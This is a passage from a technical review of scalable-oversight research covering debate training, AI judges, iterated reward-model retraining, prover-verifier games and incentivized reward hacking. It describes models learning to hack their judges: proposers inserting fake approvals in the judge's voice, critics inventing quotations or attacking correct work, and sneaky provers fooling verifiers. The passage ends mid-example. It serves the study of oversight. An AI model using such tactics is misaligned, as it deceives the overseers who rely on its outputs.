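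One set of weights played both roles. A debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
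4. The proposer's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

About half of each batch trained the policy as proposer and half as critic. The team compared this setup with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. Outside that last comparison, they used the true answers only for measurement.

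They measured the judge by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the invented example of a critic that learned to get correct solutions rejected, the judge first accepted 55 of 60 correct solutions and 5 of 40 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.79. After training, it accepted 25 of 75 correct solutions and none of the 25 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.33. The MCC falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, and the team treats a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

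A judge's MCC depends somewhat on the policy it is judging. If a judge always accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, its MCC drops by about 0.03 when the policy's share of correct solutions rises from 65% to 75%. A much larger decline needs another explanation.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Reward kept rising, accuracy and MCC fell |
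| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate's peak was only 2.1 points higher, but that is 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too confident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

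They reasonably consider the steady accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without known answers, developers training against the judge alone would probably miss the peak and end up with a worse model. If they used debate instead, they could stop training late and lose little accuracy.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and used only half of each batch to improve the solutions. Slower training would delay the decline but would not obviously lead to a higher peak, so the critic probably did more than delay the problem.

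The team also checked whether the players were still learning by having the policy from one stage of training debate slightly earlier and later versions of itself. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other. The researchers saw no sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared.

### Weaker judges, bad instructions and failed alternatives

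To weaken the judge, the team turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Hacking was faster with this judge, but one critique slowed it, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to that of the standard judge with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary runs, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

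In another test, the team instructed the proposer to give convincing but wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as under normal instructions, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win votes than arguing for a wrong answer. When the team told both the proposer and the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts were worse, but the proposer's accuracy still reached about the usual peak for debate. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. The effect of a deceptive prompt is probably easier to train away than a deceptive habit learned in earlier training.

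Several alternatives failed:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy hacked it faster than when it judged solutions singly, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.
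- **Draws and untrained critics.** Debates that allowed a draw, or that used a frozen critic, did no better than the judge alone.

The team concludes from the last result that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In the best-of-n experiments on debate, by contrast, optimizing the critic hardly mattered. The runs with frozen critics were preliminary, so they don't settle the question.

In a further experiment, the team froze the solutions and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own verdict on each, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This suggests that knowing a solution is wrong is not enough to refute it, because the critic also has to persuade the judge, and this judge may have been too hard to sway or too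 inconsistent. The judge's task was also harder than it might have been, because its instructions were to assess the final answer. Even after the critic had found a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right.

### A critic that learned false attacks

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran the training described earlier, in which proposals got better and verdicts got worse. They used a similar design and got a more worrying result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset of competition problems. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic answered the proposal once in the shorter version of the debate, while the longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

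Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, training with either version of debate did better than training an unopposed proposer and worse than training on true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' starting model, the methods were indistinguishable.

The longer debate produced worse verdicts, with the weak judge rejecting more and more of the correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn nearly every proposal, right or wrong, in harsh and emotional language. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

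A proposer can improve even while the judge rejects most of its good work. If the judge accepts, say, 30% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, training on relative rewards, as in GRPO, still favours correct solutions. But the difference is only 25 percentage points, compared with 75 if the judge accepted 90% and 15%. The proposer has less to learn from as the critic gets better at false attacks, and would have nothing to learn from if the judge came to reject everything.

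Wells and colleagues present these results as an illustration rather than a firm comparison. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the unopposed proposer.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Policy solved under 67% of problems at first | Policy could already solve most problems |
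| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer where there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable with the standard judge | Got much worse with the weak judge |

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team attributes the difference mainly to *saturation*, where a model already does so well on a task that it has little room to improve. They think saturation led Wells and colleagues to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially harder. Some of the rise in accuracy may then have come from learning to solve familiar problems with fewer tokens.

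Saturation also affects what a critic learns. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 10% of its debates, and it seldom gets to practise finding them. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, the same critic can win up to 25%. The critic has an incentive to attack correct work in both cases, but honest criticism can be rewarded more often in the second.

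The evidence that word limits matter is more direct. When the DeepMind team set no limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because length impressed the judge. The team expects a critic to hack the judge unless something restrains it, and the two studies are consistent on this point. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

Wells and colleagues blame the reward, which the critic gets only for rejections, and the critic's advantage in speaking last. But the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, under the same kind of reward, and the judge's verdicts held up. Speaking last may matter mostly when the judge is weak or the critic has room for a long attack. DeepMind's rebuttals gave the proposer the last word and helped only the weakened judge, which fits this explanation. But they also made the debate longer, so either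 change could have helped.

Finally, the studies emphasise different measures of success. Both had good results for proposer accuracy, but only DeepMind's had a good result for the judge's reliability. Which measure matters more depends partly on how long training continues. Wells and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, and even their unopposed proposer kept improving, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent. A longer run might have shown whether the proposer would keep improving as its reward became less informative. No experiment has varied saturation, word limits and turn order separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

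### Kinds of learned judge hacking

Both studies' researchers read transcripts to see what the players had learned.

| Player | Kind of hacking | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Adds remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic that approve the solution | DeepMind, mainly without a critic |
| Proposer | Uses authoritative language in place of a justification | DeepMind, without a critic |
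| Proposer | Declares the problem itself flawed | DeepMind, occasionally with a critic too |
| Critic | Quibbles over ambiguous wording | DeepMind |
| Critic | Invents quotations or errors | DeepMind, with the weakened judge |
| Critic | Relies on length, emphasis or emotional language | Both studies |
| Critic | Agrees at first and attacks in its last turn | Wells and colleagues |

Without a critic, the proposer spoke for other participants in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

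One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch, and got 128. But the ninth letter may already have been typed, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are still untyped at lunch, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of untyped letters gives 704. The proposer's solution included made-up approvals from the critic and the judge. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the solution.

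Debate sometimes worked as intended. In another problem, the proposer found the smallest value at which an equation might have three positive solutions and assumed that it did. The critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that the equation has only one real solution at that value. The judge then correctly rejected the answer.

Instructions did little to keep the critic honest. DeepMind's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But because its reward was 1 − r, each confirmation lost it votes, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

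Hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded for true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The policy trained against the judge showed a smaller gap in reward. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses may be the same for every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

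### Prover-estimator debate

A critic can also fail because the error is too hard to find. Suppose a proposer claims that a very large number is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not, but finding a factor could take longer than the age of the universe. The proposer divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but not which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose. This problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, arose in earlier experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

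In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the opponent no longer has to find the error. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover wins points from the estimator if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous one in the direction the prover named, and loses points to the estimator if they contradict it in the other direction.

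In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor, while holding that exactly one contains a factor and that the number is therefore not prime. If the prover picks an interval at random and claims that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it would have to know where the factor is to do better.

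Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can match any prover in this way, using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can always earn a reward if its argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The honest prover's expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

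The claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 when two thirds of them do. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. With two levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/64 for the first and 1/1,000 for the second. The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than for long chains of deduction, where even an honest prover may earn too little to learn from. When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject the claim even if it is true.

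The proofs also suggest that developers should update the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover faces an estimator that has already adapted to it. The DeepMind experiment, which used ordinary debate, instead trained both roles together.

### A failed attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. Their prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The claims were about QuALITY stories, and larger AI models stood in for the person who judges the final claim. After every round of debates, they trained the estimator to reduce its *Brier score*, the average of (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. They updated the prover with GRPO after every fifth round.

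Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from its starting point remained almost flat. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds and looked no better.

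Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. A proof about equilibria does not guarantee that training will reach one, but their experiment is weak evidence that it cannot. The main run lasted up to 100 rounds, which allows about 20 updates of the prover, and the flat KL divergence means that the prover hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows a failure to learn rather than a model that responded to the incentives and learned the wrong thing. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator.

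The conditions that the proofs require were also missing from the start. The prover could not divide a claim sensibly, the estimator could not judge the parts, and the AI models that judged the final claims gave noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the limitations of their study, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The larger models' failure slightly supports their view, but those runs were short too.

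Their planned follow-up would be a better test. They would first make the final verdicts reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train a prover against it. If a prover that can break claims down coherently still failed to learn, the case for a structural mismatch would be much stronger.

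## Frozen judges and judges retrained during optimization

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer and critic adapted to each other, but the judge received no updates, so it kept any weakness it started with. Training the judge too is an obvious remedy.

According to an argument from online discussions of AI alignment, retraining judges during optimization could defeat Goodhart's law altogether, because the law applies only to a fixed target. A policy can exploit a fixed score because a trick that works once keeps working. If the score instead comes from a game against opponents who adapt, a trick stops working once they learn to penalize it. The opponents don't have to make the score more accurate, as long as they keep finding cases in which the policy fails.

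One reply is that someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. Whoever picks or labels the difficult cases is also a proxy for what the developers want, and the policy can learn to exploit that proxy instead. Another reply is that contests between a policy and a judge are unstable, because one side tends to dominate. The policy exploits a judge that falls behind, and has nothing to learn from one that learns to reject everything.

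Adapting the critic in a debate also differs from adapting the judge. An adapting critic supplies new attacks, but a frozen judge still decides which of them succeed. Retraining the judge changes those decisions and requires labels.

### The retraining loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop that many developers use:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
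2. A labeller decides which answer is better.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, usually together with those from earlier rounds.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the original policy or the latest one.
5. They repeat the process with the new policy.

The retraining loop counters distribution shift because each new reward model learns from the kind of answers the policy now gives. In the earlier example of the judge with 89% accuracy, heavy optimization raised the number of persuasive errors per 1,000 outputs from 10 to about 600. If the labeller knows the truth, the new judge would get about 600 correctly labelled examples of the old judge's worst mistake. But if the labeller approved 99% of them, as the old judge did, about 594 would be labelled as good, and the new judge would learn the mistake more firmly than the old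 one did.

Even with perfect labels, the policy can shift to a rarer error, which needs only moderately more optimization pressure to become dominant. A successful round of retraining would therefore delay the next failure but might not prevent it.

In experiments, the trusted labels come from answer keys or from a larger model that stands in for the human labeller. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where neither exists. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes what can happen without trusted labels. In its environments, the observed reward includes an unintended bonus for hacking, and a reward model that kept fitting that reward would learn the bonus.

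Some methods update the reward model without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's latest outputs into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones and trains the reward model on the rest. This can sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes, but it seems unlikely to reveal that a confident score is wrong.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead gives more weight to old labels on answers that the policy now gives more often. In the judge example, each labelled persuasive error would count 60 times as much as before. Without additional data, the method reached a higher final reward than standard training, but it cannot reweight an error that is absent from the old data.

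### A judge that sees 4 of 36 cells

In August 2026, researchers published an improved version of the 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits. They added consultancy, varied the optimization pressure and tested both frozen and retrained judges.

The experimenters used six image datasets, each with ten classes. Three were existing sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST) and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They made the other three by "whitening" these, so that every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, and a simple linear classifier does no better than chance.

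Each image was divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, received only 4 of them. In consultancy, an agent claimed that the image belonged to some class and picked all four cells. In debate, the agent made its claim and picked two cells, while a critic picked the other two to lower the judge's confidence in the claim. The agents were search procedures that calculated their best moves against the judge, so they played almost perfectly without any training.

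There are 58,905 ways to choose 4 cells out of 36. An agent given the right class could nearly always find a choice that led the judge to it, with accuracy within 2.3 percentage points of a classifier that saw the whole image. It was unclear whether agents that only maximized their score would claim the right class.

### Quantilizers

The experimenters varied the pressure by using *quantilizers*, which rank the available options by value and pick one at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1, a quantilizer chooses completely at random, and as q shrinks, it gets closer to always taking the best option.

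In general, a quantilizer starts from a trusted way of choosing, such as how a person would act. If that gives an option probability p, the quantilizer gives it at most p/q. For example, if 1 view in 1,000 makes a 3 look like an 8 to the judge, a random choice shows such a view 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks from the top 10% of views (q = 0.1) shows one at most 1% of the time, while an agent that always picks the best view might show one every time. The KL divergence from random choice is log(1/q), which here ranges from 0 to about 11 nats.

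For each class, the consultant's quantilizer averaged the judge's confidence in that class over the top fraction of views. The consultant claimed the class with the highest average and showed the judge a random view from that class's top fraction. In debate, both players chose each cell in a similar way, taking into account the moves still to come.

With no pressure, both protocols reduce to the same procedure, which averages the judge's verdict over all possible views and claims the class with the highest average. This works much better than using a single random view because the errors partly cancel out.

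### Results with a frozen judge

The frozen judge had learned only from random cells. The last three columns of the table give proposer accuracy, which is how often the claimed class was correct. "Debate" refers to the version where the players alternate one cell at a time.

| Dataset | Classifier with whole image | Judge with one random view | No pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
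|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As optimization pressure rose from none to full, consultancy's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points. On whitened FashionMNIST, the fully optimized consultant was right less often than the judge was with four random cells. Debate's accuracy changed little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started. At full pressure, debate was more accurate than consultancy on every dataset, by 5 to 23 points.

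Debate's advantage is much smaller when measured against the no-pressure baseline. Even at its best level of pressure, debate won by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. The critic kept optimization from doing damage, but optimizing with a critic improved little on averaging the weak judge's verdicts.

The judge's accuracy would have been a misleading guide to the proposer's. Under consultancy, judge accuracy rose with pressure on all six datasets, and on five of them it began to fall only near maximum pressure. Proposer accuracy, however, declined almost from the start. A stronger critic made the proposer's claims slightly more accurate but the judge's verdicts less accurate.

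### Judges trained on the players' choices

The experimenters then trained a new judge for each protocol. At every step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, the judge saw the chosen cells, and an update moved its verdict towards the true class. In the main version, the judge also saw which class the agent had claimed. Every protocol had the same search budget of 1,296 possible plays per image.

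| Protocol, with a trained judge | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate in two turns, critic only attacks | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate in two turns, critic names a rival class at the start | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Debate in two turns, critic names a rival class at the end | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| Debate in four turns, all three versions | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

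Debate no longer had a clear lead over consultancy. Its best result was 0.8 points higher, and the four-turn debates scored 6 to 10 points lower, for reasons the experimenters could not clearly explain.

The critic seems to have helped mainly by protecting against hacking, keeping the agent away from the rare views that fool the judge. The results fit this explanation, which predicts that the critic's benefit should vanish once training has removed those weaknesses. The theory of debate predicts that a critic helps by exposing errors the judge could not find alone, a benefit that should survive once the judge has learned how the players choose their cells. A control experiment also supports the hacking explanation. When the experimenters hid which player had revealed which cells, judges that knew the claimed class did about as well as before, so they were making little use of the contest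 between the players.

Results from the trained judges also give some support to the moving-target argument. Against the frozen judge, a more thorough search made the consultant's claims worse. With trained judges in a follow-up experiment, searching 1,296 views instead of 324 raised accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST from 73.6% to 76.6%. A judge of the same design that had learned only from random views reached 64.6% when its verdicts were averaged over all the views. But retraining gained very little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 47.0% with it and 46.1% without.

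Retraining a judge during optimization can fail if the judge is trained on the wrong objective. In one experiment, judges were trained to say only whether the proposer's claim was correct. Their training loss fell steadily, but for ten of the thirteen judges, the proposer's accuracy dropped to about 10%, the rate for random guessing. The judges may have learned to reject every claim, which is right 90% of the time when nine claims in ten are wrong.

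The critic's scoring rule also mattered. When the judge could not see the claims and the critic had to name a class at the start, the critic often named the same class as the agent, so neither player gained anything by revealing useful cells. The agent still claimed the right digit about 94% of the time in the two-turn version, but the judge was right only 58% of the time. Having the critic name its class at the end avoided this problem.

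### Limits of the image task

The most important limitation is that the judge was trained on the true class of every image. Anyone who had those labels could train the agent on them directly. The experiment was meant to test the theoretical assumption that limited computing power is the judge's only weakness, so the setup suits that question better than practical use.

Images may also be poorly suited to debate. A judge can learn a lot about a picture from four random cells but can rarely answer a question about a book from four random lines, so simple averaging may be an unusually strong baseline for images. The critic also uses two of the four cells, and the players cannot explain what they reveal. When the experimenters let the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell, the signals mostly repeated the claimed class and accuracy barely changed.

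The trained judges also faced weaker opponents, since 1,296 views are only 2.2% of the total. The players calculated their moves afresh at each step, so only the judge was learning. This removes the instability that critics of the moving-target argument worry about, but a language-model policy would be learning at the same time as its judge.

### Language models that learn alongside their judges

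*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early experiment that trained both the Claude 2 debaters and their judge. Two copies of a debater argued for opposite answers to a QuALITY question without seeing each other's arguments. Software checked their quotations against the story, which the judge could not read. Each debater was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the other one, while the judge learned to predict the correct answer, using the answer key as training labels.

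| Training step | Judge with arguments | Judge with the question only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures come from 500 questions that the researchers kept out of training. The judge that saw no arguments trained on the same answers and did not improve, so the other judge must have learned something about evaluating arguments. All three versions of the judge faced the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, so the comparison between them is fair.

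The comparison does not show what would have happened if the debaters had trained against a frozen judge, because these debaters had adapted to one that was learning. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy depended less on which debater was stronger, but it still depended on this heavily. Proposer accuracy could not change because the researchers assigned the answers.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran more rounds. Their prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored the solutions. The researchers instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded it for convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In each round, they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all earlier provers,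 labelled using the answer key, and then trained the prover against it.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps in later rounds to fool the verifier. How soon a verifier became robust depended on its size:

- A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps after the initial round.
- A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.
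- With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers.
- A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary training, which they call "iterative goodharting". The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in each successive round, though one size of verifier got somewhat worse over the rounds. A verifier trained this way resisted other kinds of attack better in some cases but not all.

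In the version with roles, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work as the rounds went on. The helpful prover was less accurate than a prover trained on correctness alone, but that prover's solutions became almost unreadable. In the version without roles, a pilot study with some design flaws found no significant change in the contractors' accuracy. A more robust verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check the solutions.

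### Repeated reward-model updates

Wolf and colleagues tested how long the gains from retraining last. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Most settings had eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, provided each round restarted from the original policy.

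Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse, even though they had no more data than in the first round, so the fresh outputs themselves must have helped. Improvement slowed after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting.

Policies that had overoptimized were hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. By then the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, which left little for training to select from. Mixing the latest policy's weights with those of its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but it could not repair the worst runs.

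The loop also isn't guaranteed to settle, meaning to reach a reward model that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of the policy it produced. A known theorem guarantees convergence only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally breaks this condition. The condition fails badly in the invented judge example, where, at β = 0.02, lowering the approval of persuasive errors from 99% to 90% cuts their share of the outputs from 60% to under 2%.

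*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step instead of once per round. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from about 58% to below 52% around step 120. With the updated one, accuracy did not collapse and reached 58.05%. The trusted labels came from a program that compared answers with a key. When the program accepted an answer, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 37% of the correct answers, often because of their format. The reward model was needed to recognise the correct answers that the program missed, which is much easier than judging work without a key.

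Accurate labels can still mislead training if they measure something slightly different from what matters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a model so that, on prompts with a common trigger phrase, its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, without favoring the word itself. But only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the resulting comparisons, while only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Training on these comparisons with PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

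Retraining did not fix this quickly, and developers who stopped after three rounds would have seen no benefit. The word spread just as fast in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and only a little in round five. By then, so many of the new comparisons had the word in both answers that the reward model no longer learned to favour it from them. The answers' quality also improved more slowly in round five.

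A weak overseer may be unable to learn even from correct labels. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found in small simulations that retraining was particularly likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They argue that ordinary training does not account for how the policy's outputs will affect the next reward model, so the policy exploits errors that retraining then reinforces. The simplest form of their remedy adjusts an answer's reward by the change in its score between the last two reward models. An answer whose score has just dropped was probably overrated, so the method lowers its reward.

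They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 817 questions. A version that consulted the source of the true preferences while selecting answers beat ordinary retraining in 63.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. A version that did not consult that source won 54.6%, with 374 ties, so the gain was small where trusted information was scarce. They did not compare either version with a frozen reward model, so the results don't show whether ordinary retraining had done any harm.

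A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a better-hidden form of hacking. Trusted labels would reveal it, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a way to test how well a judge performs without them. Researchers would train debaters and a judge together on many tasks with known answers, freeze the judge, and then train debaters against it on a new task whose answers they had withheld. The result would show whether the robustness the judge gained from retraining carries over to questions for which it has received no labels.

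## Rewarding a model for fooling the overseer as a test

Even that test could miss a weakness, because ordinary training rewards debaters for winning the judge's approval, not for finding the judge's mistakes. If the debaters never come across those mistakes, the judge looks more reliable than it is. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 known types of exploit, and had more trouble than expected getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect this was because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Whether training exposes a weakness can therefore depend on which model the researchers train.

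One remedy, called *incentivized reward hacking*, is to reward the model for exploiting the overseer's mistakes. A sandwiching experiment already has a trusted reference for checking results. Researchers can also use that reference in training, giving the highest reward to outputs that the overseer rates highly and the reference rates poorly. If the model still does good work, the overseer has passed a harder test than ordinary training. This test is also stronger than the deceptive prompts in the DeepMind debate experiment, because training could gradually remove the prompts' effect.

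The idea is one of several related tests. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) argued that sandwiching will stop working once no one who knows more than the overseers can be hired. One alternative is to put a deliberate flaw into an answer. The altered answer is almost certainly worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. But it is hard to make such flaws resemble the ones that models produce naturally. Leike's next step was to train models to subvert the oversight themselves, with flaws as subtle and severe as possible.

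### The reward

A simple version of the incentive appears in *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, which selects among a model's solutions to maths problems by

(1 − ε) × R_weak − ε × R_strong.

R_weak is the score from a weak reward model, which serves as the overseer, and R_strong is the score from a stronger one or from the answer key. The parameter ε sets how strong the incentive is. At ε = 0, this is ordinary best-of-n selection.

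Suppose the overseer gives one solution 0.90 and another 0.89, while the reference gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Ordinary selection takes the first. At ε = 0.05, the first scores 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 and the second scores 0.95 × 0.89 − 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84, so selection takes the bad solution, and the overseer's score drops by only 0.01. The same happened in the experiment, where the share of correct solutions fell a long way before the weak reward model's score did.

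When used for training, this formula also shrinks the reward for good work that the overseer judges correctly. For example, when both scores are 0.9 and ε is 0.4, the output earns only 0.18. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a research post from 2025, uses a reward that avoids this problem. It also favours a high score from the overseer and a low one from the reference, and a parameter sets the strength of this incentive, but it equals the ordinary reward whenever the two scores agree. An earlier version without this property had made training worse even when the overseer had no flaws.

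### A word game with simulated overseers

The 2025 experiment used a simplified form of the party game CodeNames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches a bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guessed.

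In an invented game, the clue is "ocean" and the guesser ranks the words as *wave*, *ship*, *beach*, *whale*, *island*, *spoon* and so on. *Beach* and *spoon* are bad words, so the true score is 2.

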